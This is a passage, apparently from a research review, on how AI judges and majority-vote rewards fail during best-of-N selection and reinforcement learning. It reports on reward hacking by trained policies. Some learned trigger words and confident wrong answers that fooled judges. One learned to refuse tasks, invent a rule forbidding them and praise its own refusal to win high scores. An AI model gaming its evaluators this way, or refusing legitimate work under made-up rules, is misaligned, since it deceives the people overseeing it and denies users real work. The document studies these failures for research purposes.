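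Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, attribute the harm from best-of-N to the winner's curse, which gets worse as the number of candidates grows. In a synthetic test, they scored 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the scores accurate except at the very top, where a higher score meant lower quality. As N increased, true quality rose and then fell.

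Even when only the top 5% of scores were faulty, best-of-N did clearly worse than a softer rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring response, once there were about 50 candidates or more. With 50 candidates, best-of-N picks from the faulty 5% about 92% of the time. The softer rule raised true quality by around 10%, but choosing how soft to make it required some true scores.

Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that true quality can switch between rising and falling at most once as N grows. This holds for best-of-N if true quality switches at most once as the judge's score increases, but if it rises and falls repeatedly with the score, it can also switch several times as N grows. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) derive a finite best number of candidates for a misaligned judge, and find the same pattern when a Mistral model judges a Llama model's maths answers.

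Search doesn't always reduce quality. If quality and errors are independent and normally distributed, and the errors have the same spread for every response, the chosen response keeps improving as N grows, though more slowly than its score suggests. *From Curiosity to Caution* shows that even with a perfect judge, quality rises only in proportion to about √(2 log N), and Afrin and Shihab's upper limit on how much the score overstates quality grows at the same rate. Quality falls when the highest scores are especially unreliable. The optimistic rule makes that more likely because it gives a bonus to responses on which the judge's scores vary most.

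### Ties at the top of the scale

Taking the maximum also gives many responses the top score, so the system has to choose among them at random. The same problem arose with yes/no verdicts.

Ties are already a serious problem for ordinary judges. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different scores. It gave the same score to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, and 99% of the time the highest-scoring response tied with at least one other.

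The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would consider acceptable. But much of that correlation came from recognising that some prompts lead to better responses than others, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to one prompt. Selecting responses by the judge's scores gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. Landesberg gives an example with four responses of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the top score, the system picks one at random and gets an average quality of 0.74, although the best response was worth 0.90.

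Keeping the highest of several scores would create more ties. Suppose a judge gives full marks to a strong answer in half of its rationales and to a weaker answer in a quarter of them. If the judge writes one rationale per answer, both answers get full marks about 13% of the time. If it writes eight per answer and keeps the highest score, both get full marks about 90% of the time. The average of the eight scores would usually still favour the strong answer.

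This also qualifies the earlier calculation for normally distributed marks, in which the maximum kept rising with the number of rationales. Real scales have a top, and once a response reaches it, further rationales can't raise its score but can still raise the scores of weaker responses, which narrows the gap.

Comparing responses directly can remove many ties. When Landesberg asked the same judge to pick the better response in each of 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the judge achieved 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. But comparing every pair did worse than scoring responses separately in a stricter test with four responses and a limited budget. Direct comparison alone also wouldn't fix the optimistic rule, because a judge that keeps the most favourable rationale for each response would still be comparing two favourable rationales.

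### A maximum over responses and rationales

Best-of-N with an optimistic judge combines these problems. Suppose eight responses are equally good, and the judge writes eight rationales for each, giving a mark with each rationale. The marks have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The system keeps the response with the highest of the 64 marks, and that mark overstates quality by 2.34σ on average. If the system averages each response's marks first, the highest average overstates quality by only 0.50σ.

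The effect on accuracy is clearer with yes/no verdicts. Suppose a policy writes one clear correct answer (q = 0.9), three defensible wrong answers (q = 0.3) and four absurd ones (q = 0.02). The system picks the answer with the highest combined score and breaks ties at random. The table shows how often it picks a correct answer from these eight, and from 64 in the same proportions, assuming independent verdicts.

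| Rule | 8 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict per answer | 56% | 49% |
| Optimistic, 8 rationales | 23% | 23% |
| Mean, 8 rationales | 99% | over 99% |
| Pessimistic, 8 rationales | 50% | 99% |

The optimistic rule does much worse than a single verdict, even though it uses eight times as many rationales. It almost always accepts the correct answer, but it usually also accepts all three defensible wrong answers, so it has to choose at random. Writing more answers doesn't help, because the new wrong answers reach the top score as well.

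The pessimistic rule improves greatly with more answers. It rejects each correct answer more than half the time, but when the pool contains eight correct answers, it nearly always accepts at least one. Stroebl and colleagues likewise note that, for verifiers in general, wrongful rejections matter less under resampling because the system can keep generating answers until a correct one passes. This weakens the main argument for optimism in search, where a strict judge mostly adds computing time.

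The exception is a problem on which the judge rejects nearly every correct answer. Suppose the one correct answer among the eight is unusual and also has q = 0.3. Verdicts then can't distinguish it from the three defensible wrong answers, so no rule for combining them can pick it more than a quarter of the time. The mean rule gets very close to that limit, while the optimistic rule reaches 22% because it sometimes accepts an absurd answer too.

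## What policies learn when trained against AI judges

Best-of-N sampling can exploit only the judge errors that a policy's responses already trigger. Training can do more damage because rewarding a response makes similar ones more common, which changes the mix of responses the judge scores. As a result, the judge's error rate may rise from low to very high over the course of training.

No published experiment seems to have trained a policy on the highest verdict over a judge's own rationales. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty rewards that appeared up to September 2026 and describes no such experiment. It covers two methods for combining the verdicts of correlated judges, but nobody had tested either in reinforcement learning. In the closest training experiments, the judge gives one verdict on each response, or the reward is an average, as with Rentschler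 and Roberts' panel. These experiments show which of a judge's errors a policy learns to exploit.

### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Suppose two judges each accept 30% of wrong answers. The first accepts them at random, while the second accepts every wrong answer that has a certain feature and rejects the rest. The two judges would get the same score on a benchmark. But a policy trained against the second judge can learn to produce the feature and get more than 30% of its wrong answers accepted, which it couldn't learn to do against the first.

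Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It samples several responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward, rᵢ, with the rewards of its whole group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The result is the response's advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative one less likely.

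Random judging errors shrink the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers. If the judge accepts correct answers at rate T and wrong ones at rate F, regardless of what else the answers contain, a correct answer earns T − F more on average. The theory that Gupta and Joshi review predicts that the speed of learning is proportional to T − F, so learning stops when T − F is zero and reverses when it is negative. In one experiment they describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when the researchers flipped 30%.

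The choice of rule matters even for random errors. Suppose T is 0.8, F is 0.3 and the verdicts are independent. The difference is 0.5 with a single verdict or the mean of eight, but only 0.06 with the best of eight, because the judge accepts nearly everything. With a very strict judge, the best of eight instead increases the difference, from 0.28 to 0.79 if T is 0.3 and F is 0.02. GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces both effects, to roughly a threefold loss and a twofold gain when half the answers are correct.

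*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random grading errors with errors that a policy could trigger. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, so a program could check every answer exactly. The researchers built one kind of error at a time into the program and trained two models against each version. The table shows how often each model answered new problems correctly.

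| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a word linked to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

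The last two errors differ only in the word involved, which is a polite word in one and a programming word in the other. The policy put the polite word at the start of a mostly sound calculation. It then earned full marks whether or not the answer was right, so it stopped improving. With the programming word, the policy began to write code-like text and make up the output, and it lost the ability to do the arithmetic.

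Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage under the true checker of all outputs that contain a trigger. A negative value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be worse than the others. They then trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Two of the phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but the first appeared in 12.8% of the model's initial outputs and the second in 5.9%. Accuracy ended at about 2% with the first phrase and 89% with the second. The policy dropped the second phrase as it learned to answer correctly. An error therefore does the most harm when the policy already triggers it often and the outputs that trigger it tend to be worse than the rest.

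Accepting near misses is the error most like accepting defensible wrong answers, since most of the work behind a near miss may be sound. By about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, and learning stalled. The researchers then had the checker accept near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, probably because it taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Accepting near misses also did more harm to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. That model's accuracy declined at every tolerance except the tightest.

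Wrongful rejection did much less damage. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. This weakens the case for scoring a response by its best justification, which treats wrongful rejection as the main danger. But the policy recovered only because it found another form that the checker accepted. If a judge rejects every correct answer to some kind of problem, the policy has nothing to learn from, and one favourable rationale could help substantially.

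### If an error fires half the time

The trigger always worked in the experiments above, but Egashira and colleagues also tried triggers that worked only some of the time. When the programming word worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. The Qwen model started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. When the word worked 50% of the time, the policy didn't exploit it and learned almost as quickly as with a perfect checker. The 50% result applies only to this trigger. For the milder errors, they report that training improved as the errors became less frequent.

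A plausible reason is that correct answers can earn more reward than wrong answers that use an unreliable trigger. A wrong answer containing the word earns 0.5 on average, which is above the average reward when only 20% of answers are correct. Once accuracy passes 50%, the same answer earns less than average and training discourages it. If the trigger always works, a correct answer can never earn more than a wrong one containing the trigger.

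What follows is an inference, not an experimental result. Suppose a certain kind of wrong answer fools an AI judge half the time, so q = 0.5. If every judge call is independent, the chance that at least one of eight rationales accepts the answer is

1 − (1 − 0.5)⁸ = 255/256 ≈ 99.6%.

Even three rationales would give a rate of 87.5%, above the rate that nearly caused a collapse. Taking the mean of eight verdicts would still give an average reward of 0.5.

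In the arithmetic task, the checker rejected all other wrong answers, so taking a maximum would not have raised their scores. Using the trigger would earn the policy a higher score unless its accuracy exceeded 99.6%, and neither model was that accurate even with a perfect checker. On these assumptions, the optimistic rule would turn an almost harmless error into nearly the same error that reduced the Qwen model's accuracy to 0.6%.

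The study's design only partly fits these assumptions. The checker was a fixed rule that gave one verdict per response and wrote no rationale. Egashira and colleagues don't say whether it made a fresh random draw for each response. If it did, eight independent calls would be a natural extension. But if the error was fixed for certain responses, repeated calls would return the same verdict and taking the maximum would change nothing.

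A real judge probably falls somewhere in between. If the correlation between verdicts is 0.3, as in Han's main example, taking the best of eight would mean accepting the wrong answer about 90% of the time. The inference therefore holds when verdicts are moderately correlated, but fails if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

Gupta and Joshi attribute the harmless result at 50% to a low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage depends on the true checker, so it doesn't change when the faulty checker fires less often. How often the judge rewards a pattern seems more relevant.

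### Which loopholes a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used that rate to predict which flaw in a judge a policy would exploit first. They call their measure exposure:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses that contain the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts.

With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2.1% of them and passes 61% of the time is rewarded about 3.3 times per step.

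The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved maths problems, and the judge compared each response with the correct answer. The researchers tracked 14 known tricks across 36 main runs with seven judges. The tricks rarely appeared naturally (19 times in 174,760 responses), so the researchers planted examples in the data for an earlier round of fine-tuning. Without planted examples, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps.

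The policy exploited at least one trick in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most readily came first in only six of those runs, and the most common trick in only two. The team then ran six more tests with two planted tricks each, choosing pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six. The number of steps before use of a trick rose sharply was roughly inversely proportional to the trick's exposure.

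These were all surface tricks. The detectors ignored any response that contained real mathematical work, so the experiment can't show whether policies learn defensible wrong answers. The same arithmetic suggests that policies could learn those sooner than surface tricks, because a policy that often fails a problem already produces many plausible wrong answers without anyone planting them.

The optimistic rule can also make a judge easier to exploit. If a judge rarely accepts a trick, taking the best of eight rationales can raise its acceptance rate almost eightfold. One of the judges accepted one trick on 13% of problems, and the policy exploited it in one of three runs. A fine-tuned version of that judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the trick on 63% of problems, and the policy exploited it in all three runs. With eight independent rationales,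 the first judge could accept the trick on up to 67% of problems. The figure would be lower if the judge reliably accepted the trick on some problems and reliably rejected it on others.

But scoring each response by its best justification would not help every exploit. Training reinforces a response only if its reward exceeds its group's average, and this rule raises the average too. In one run, the policy did not adopt the trick that Lyu and colleagues had expected to win, because the judge accepted it 30% of the time and the policy's ordinary responses 26%. The rule should help an exploit most when the policy's other wrong answers have almost no chance of passing.

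Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On those problems, a trick that the judge accepted was often the only response in its group to receive any reward, so its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on easy problems.

Training outcomes also depend partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs against a yes/no judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses. In another experiment, researchers planted eight biases in judges, and the policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps.

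### Learning to write fluent wrong answers

Cai and colleagues showed that a good explanation can lead a judge to accept a wrong answer, but they did not show whether a policy would learn to write one. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence that it would. Wang trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems. The judge saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No".

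The smaller policy started with an accuracy of 33%. The table shows the results of training it against seven judges. Wang set each judge's cutoff so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
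| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Every judge became much easier to fool, although its parameters never changed, because the policy had moved towards wrong answers that the judge accepted. One solution from the larger policy correctly works out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gives the total as 31 instead of 41. The Qwen 7B judge accepted it. Wang found that the accepted wrong answers were typically confident solutions with a wrong setup or an arithmetic slip, so they are defensible errors rather than surface tricks.

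To check whether weak training explained some of this, Wang repeated the training with the true answer as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, whereas no judge raised it by more than about 4 points at any stage, so the judges' errors probably held it back. The smaller policy made no clear gain even with the true reward, so its failure to improve is not evidence against the judges, though its steep losses under the weakest judges are.

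Wang also asked what determines how quickly and how deeply a policy fools its judge. The judge's accuracy seemed to matter more than the gap in ability between judge and policy, at least for depth. Judges that were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones ended up less deeply fooled, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 pairings of judge and policy. A wider gap did not always slow the policy down. The 0.5B policy faced a wider gap against the 3B judge than the 1.5B policy did against the 7B judge, but it took only about 26 steps, compared with 90, to get its judge to accept half of the share of wrong answers that the judge had originally rejected. Still, 12 pairings are too few to rule out the theory that the gap determines the pace.

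Larger judges could still be fooled. The three with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. The deceptive answers were partly specific to the judge. When a small Llama model re-scored the answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges, it accepted only some of them, and it rarely accepted those that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge.

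These judges answered in one word, so there were no rationales from which to take the highest score. The results show that a policy can learn to write defensible wrong answers when each response gets a single verdict, which is a stricter test than taking the best of eight.

### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges that reason first with judges that give a score immediately. They trained a range of smaller Qwen judges on scores from gpt-oss-120b, a strong model they used as the standard of quality. The reasoning judges also had access to its written reasoning. The judges then supplied the reward for policies that answered general requests, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers.

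Policies readily hacked the judges that didn't reason. Their scores from the training judge approached the maximum of 9 while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this. When policies were trained against reasoning judges, both scores rose, which looked like a success. The scores from gpt-oss-120b climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply.

Liu and colleagues read the responses of the most successful policy, which started as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that it had learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that forbade it, and add a favourable review of its own refusal. It did so in all 100 responses they inspected. The strategy still worked on gpt-oss-120b with a judging prompt changed to target it. It also worked on GPT-4.1 in a public benchmark, where the policy beat the baseline model in about 90% of creative writing comparisons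 and ranked above several far stronger models.

These responses contained no serious attempt at the task, so they weren't defensible errors in the ordinary sense. The policy had instead learned to give the judge a rationale for a high score. Under the optimistic rule, such a response would get a high score if just one of the judge's rationales repeated the favourable review. The experiment didn't test this, because its judges wrote one rationale per response and the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities.

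The reasoning judges' apparent success also depended on copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. When the researchers trained a 4B reasoning judge without examples of that reasoning, it agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as closely as the judge trained with them (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). But policies hacked it much as they hacked a judge that didn't reason. Perhaps the judges that copied the reasoning also learned gpt-oss-120b's blind spots, and so trained the policies to exploit them.

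### Why cheap judges often work well

Developers do train good models with AI judges, despite these weaknesses. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) tested a dozen judges on medical, legal and financial questions. For each question, the judge had a list of criteria (a rubric) and decided whether the response met each one. The policies were Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. After training, three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) graded them.

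On average, policies trained against Gemma 4 26B scored one percentage point lower than those trained against the best judge in each test, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Gemma's estimated grading cost was 98.8% lower than that of the expensive models. The judges that agreed most closely with the expensive models didn't always train the best policies.

This result is compatible with the hacking experiments partly because the type of errors a judge makes matters more than the number. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B agreed with the expensive graders about equally well (both had an F1 score of about 0.76). The policy trained with Gemma as its judge was one of the best, but the one trained with Qwen3-8B ended up worse than it started. Plesner and colleagues don't identify the cause, but if Qwen3-8B was easier to exploit, that would explain the difference.

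*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes a harmless case, in which the flaws already existed in a set of programming tests rather than being planted. According to Gupta and Joshi, the flaws raised the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and the tests didn't wrongly accept answers more often over 800 steps. The flaws were specific to the tests for particular tasks, so the policy had no general trick to learn.

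Training time may matter too. Plesner and colleagues trained for about 100 steps, while the policies in the reasoning-judge experiment took several hundred to find their most effective exploit. The comparison is rough because Plesner and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high. They also didn't test specifically for reward hacking, and their graders were language models, which a trained policy might also fool.

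A policy's rubric score can also rise while its answers get worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B policy on medical questions with a reward that added up points for each criterion. The policy's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the usual medical rubrics but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians. It earned easy points with long, unfocused answers that buried the important advice. Plesner and colleagues scored their medical policies with the usual kind of rubric, so they might have missed a similar loss.

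The same work provides rare evidence that an aggregation rule can change what a policy learns. When the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but required a response to meet every criterion in a group, the policy regained about a third of what it had lost on the physicians' criteria. This rule resembles taking the minimum, but it combines verdicts on different criteria rather than several rationales about one response.

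The cheap-judge result is good evidence that training can work despite many judging errors when each criterion gets one verdict. It may not hold under the optimistic rule, which scores a response by its best justification and so could almost always reward an error that the judge makes only occasionally.

### When every response gets the same score

Training can also stall, because a policy learns nothing when every response in a group gets the same reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened when judges used different formats on medical and scientific questions.

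When judges rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of giving a true/false verdict, fewer pairs of responses tied in all eight settings, and fewer groups tied completely in seven. Policies trained on the ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with the stronger judge. The ratings were not consistently more accurate, so much of the benefit probably came from finer distinctions between responses.

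Zhang and colleagues also found that judges that gave a verdict before writing their critique produced the best policies in 12 of 16 settings. The advantage of this order was largest with the weaker judge. The researchers suggest that a bad critique can pull a weak judge towards the wrong verdict. The optimistic rule is especially vulnerable, because a single bad critique in a response's favour can raise its score.

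They didn't test a maximum. The table shows the chance that all eight responses in a group get the same yes/no reward, extending the earlier calculation for q = 0.3 to other values of q.

| q of every response | One verdict each | Best of eight each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 85% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 66% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 43% | almost 100% |

Taking the maximum makes ties much more likely once the judge accepts responses fairly often, but rarer when the judge rejects nearly everything. The optimistic rule helps training most in the second case. Suppose a group contains one unusual correct answer, which a single verdict accepts with probability q = 0.3, and seven absurd ones with q = 0.02. With the best of eight verdicts, the correct answer earns a reward 94% of the time and each absurd answer 15% of the time. The policy gets a useful signal from a problem it would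 otherwise learn almost nothing from.

That advantage fades as the policy learns. Once most of its responses have a moderate chance of passing, the optimistic rule accepts nearly all of them, so the reward no longer separates better responses from worse ones. The extra signal also comes on hard problems, where a policy is most likely to find a loophole.

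## Training on a model's agreement with itself

Training can also reward a policy for agreeing with itself. Self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, has a language model solve the same problem many times and keeps the most common final answer. It needs no judge because it scores an answer only by how many chains of reasoning lead to it. Researchers later used this vote as a training reward. Their experiments show a case in which averaging fails badly, even though the mean rule usually looks safer than the maximum.

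### Coverage and the vote

Suppose a model gets a problem right in 10% of its attempts, gives one particular wrong answer in 40%, and gives scattered wrong answers in the rest. In 50 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. This probability is called coverage, and pass@k measures it. The optimistic rule's acceptance probability has the same form, but there the judge's rationale varies instead of the model's solution. The vote corresponds to averaging because it depends on how often each answer appears. In this example, it would almost always return the common wrong answer.

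Extra samples eventually stop improving a majority vote. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) calculates that if the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, about 4/(p₁ − p₂)² samples are enough to identify the leader with 95% confidence, or 100 samples for a gap of 20 percentage points. More samples rarely change the result after that, but they can still raise coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), coverage eventually passed 95% but majority voting levelled off, because a rare correct solution doesn't change the most common answer.

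*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains the difference with two limits. Coverage depends on whether the model can ever produce a correct answer, and the vote depends on whether its most common answer is correct. The gap between them is the set of problems that the model can solve but the vote gets wrong. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the gap more generally, as pass@k minus the success rate of whatever method picks the final answer.

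A perfect check would close this gap, but a typical judge closes only part of it. In the example above, if a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, an answer picked at random from those it accepts will be correct only 25% of the time. If the judge's false-positive rate were 1%, the figure would be about 90%. Iyengar proves that false positives can lower the success rate by at most N times their average rate, where N is the number of attempts. A fairly accurate judge can therefore be enough for a short search, but a long search may need a nearly perfect one.

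Coverage can't serve as a reward without a way to check answers, because every answer the model gives has appeared at least once. The vote avoids this problem by treating an answer's popularity as a sign that it is correct.

### When agreement becomes the reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model without an answer key. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. The most common answer to a problem became its label, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the label and 0 if it didn't. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the true answers. They tested both versions on competition problems not in the training data.

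At first, training on agreement worked about as well as training on the true answers. At its peak, it roughly doubled the original model's test accuracy with each of three training sets. With two of the sets, its peak accuracy matched the peak from training on the true answers. With the hardest, a set of 17,398 competition problems called DAPO, it reached 75% of the final performance from training on the true answers.

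After about 400 to 600 steps on DAPO, the model's test accuracy started to fall, while the version trained on true answers kept improving. At the same time, the reward jumped and the model's outputs moved sharply away from those of the original model. By step 1,200, it had collapsed into responding to every problem with a few random tokens and the answer 1. For example, when asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, the model wrote "espionage—" and then 1, although the correct answer is 8. Solutions like this earn full marks as long as the model's other attempts at the problem also end in 1.

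A larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also collapsed on DAPO, but the outcome depended on the data. When the team used only the easiest third of DAPO, the 7B model didn't collapse in three passes through the problems. Its reward quickly approached 0.9, so further agreement could add little. It also remained accurate when trained on just the 30 problems of one competition, even though it ended up repeating the same answer to nearly every problem each time it tried that problem. Shafayat and colleagues suspect that a model can settle on a stable answer to each of a few problems, whereas a constant supply of new ones pushes it towards a shortcut that works on all of them.

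Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a less obvious form of collapse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science problems, using the most common of its 16 answers to each problem as the label. One problem asked how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration. The model correctly calculated 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. On another problem, it derived the right formula for a wheel's maximum speed and again answered 0. Both responses earned full marks because every other attempt at the same problem had also answered 0.

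The vote compared only the final answers, so it couldn't detect the contradiction. A judge that read the whole response probably would, but the optimistic rule could still accept the response if one rationale was based on the sound working and didn't account for the last line.

Apart from a small Llama model, only the maths-specialised Qwen models improved with vote rewards in these tests. The Llama model improved only after the researchers had fine-tuned it on worked solutions with explicit reasoning, and it gained much more if they had first trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

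Training on agreement can also stall without collapsing. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained a 7B Qwen model on the 2024 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Agreement rose much faster than it did in training on the true answers, and accuracy levelled off soon after agreement reached its limit. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1%, compared with 62.7% for training on the true answers. The 62.7% is an upper limit, since that model had trained on the answers to its own test. Using the model's confidence to improve the vote and adding a penalty for low diversity raised accuracy only to 23.5%.

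### Why the most common answer takes over

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal result that fits these experiments. If the reward is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other, training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time, training should raise its accuracy on that problem to 100%. If the two percentages are swapped, its accuracy should fall from 30% to zero.

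On many maths benchmarks, a model's majority answer is right more often than a single attempt. Training makes single attempts more like the majority, which probably explains much of the early improvement.

Chance also matters when two answers are close in probability. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes training as a race between the leading answers, and the outcome is partly random because the reward depends on the samples. If two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, the less likely one will win about 29% of majority votes over 31 samples. A few early wins could make it the more likely answer.

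GRPO, the algorithm that compares each response with its group, adds pressure against dissent. If a share v of the responses agree with the majority, the advantages are

√[(1 − v)/v] for the majority and −√[v/(1 − v)] for everyone else.

With an even split, these are 1 and −1. If 31 of 32 responses agree, they are 0.18 and −5.6, so a correct answer that disagrees with the other 31 receives a heavy penalty. *JURY-RL* (2026) cites this imbalance as one reason vote rewards eliminate variety.

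A model can also learn to give the same answer to every problem, which *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) attributes to shared parameters. An update that makes "0" more likely on one problem can make it more likely on others, where it then gets more votes. Always answering correctly would also earn the full reward, but a constant answer is much easier to learn. The paper proposes leaving the final answer out of the update, so that training changes only the reasoning.

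Voting doesn't always entrench errors. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares a model before and after 20 steps of vote training on 134 hard problems that it hadn't trained on. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them, and training corrected 13 of those (20%). Of the 68 that were originally right, only 3 became wrong. Some of these changes must be due to random sampling, but when the researchers split the trained model's samples in half and compared the two votes, only 7% of the majority answers that were wrong in one half were right in the other. The model had probably learned something that carried over to new problems. Twenty steps is too few to show whether such gains would last, since the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed began hundreds of steps later.

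### Getting the labels from a slower model

One remedy is to generate the labels before training rather than from the current policy. Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority-vote answers as labels throughout training. Training became much more stable, and performance was similar. But fixed labels can't improve as the policy does.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tested three alternatives:

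- In the first, another model rewrites each question without changing its meaning. The majority answer to the original question becomes the label for the rewritten one, and vice versa.
- In the second, a "teacher" model votes on the labels. The teacher is a moving average of the policy, and it keeps 99% of its own parameters at each step early in training and 99.99% by the end.
- The third uses both, so the teacher's answers to one version of a question become the labels for the other.

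The table shows the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems.

| Source of the reward | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 26.2% | 21.1% | 4.6% |
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 64.1% | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Rewritten questions | 73.8% | 75.9% | 43.8% | 10.6% |
| Slow teacher | 77.8% | 91.9% | 48.5% | 14.3% |
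| Both | 79.2% | 90.5% | 49.0% | 15.1% |
| True answers | 83.6% | 85.1% | 52.9% | 20.6% |

The slow teacher beat the ordinary vote on all four tests. Training on the true answers worked best on three of them, but the slow teacher did better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The GSM8K result needs some caution because the untrained model solved only 26% of those problems, compared with 71% of the harder MATH-500 problems. Its low GSM8K score therefore probably reflects trouble with the format more than a lack of ability. Across several models and maths benchmarks, the team reports an average improvement of 3.31% over other methods that need no answer key.

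Rewriting the questions helped less, and training still collapsed on DAPO. In this method, the current policy votes on both versions of each question, so it can get the full reward by answering 0 to both. The slow teacher makes this harder because a shortcut answer gets no reward until it is also the teacher's majority answer. The teacher's labels became steadily more accurate during training, whereas the accuracy of the ordinary vote's labels rose briefly and then fell almost to zero.

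The teacher also needs to keep updating. An 8B Qwen model trained on DAPO with a frozen teacher scored 88.4% on GSM8K and 51.7% on the AMC problems, compared with 94.0% and 54.4% with an updating one. But an updating teacher eventually follows the policy, and these runs lasted only about 300 steps, so the method may delay a collapse without ruling it out.

*JURY-RL* goes further by using the vote only to propose an answer, which a formal proof check then confirms or rejects. The check provides what coverage needs, an independent way to recognize correct answers, but only for problems that a proof checker can handle.

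### How a separate judge differs

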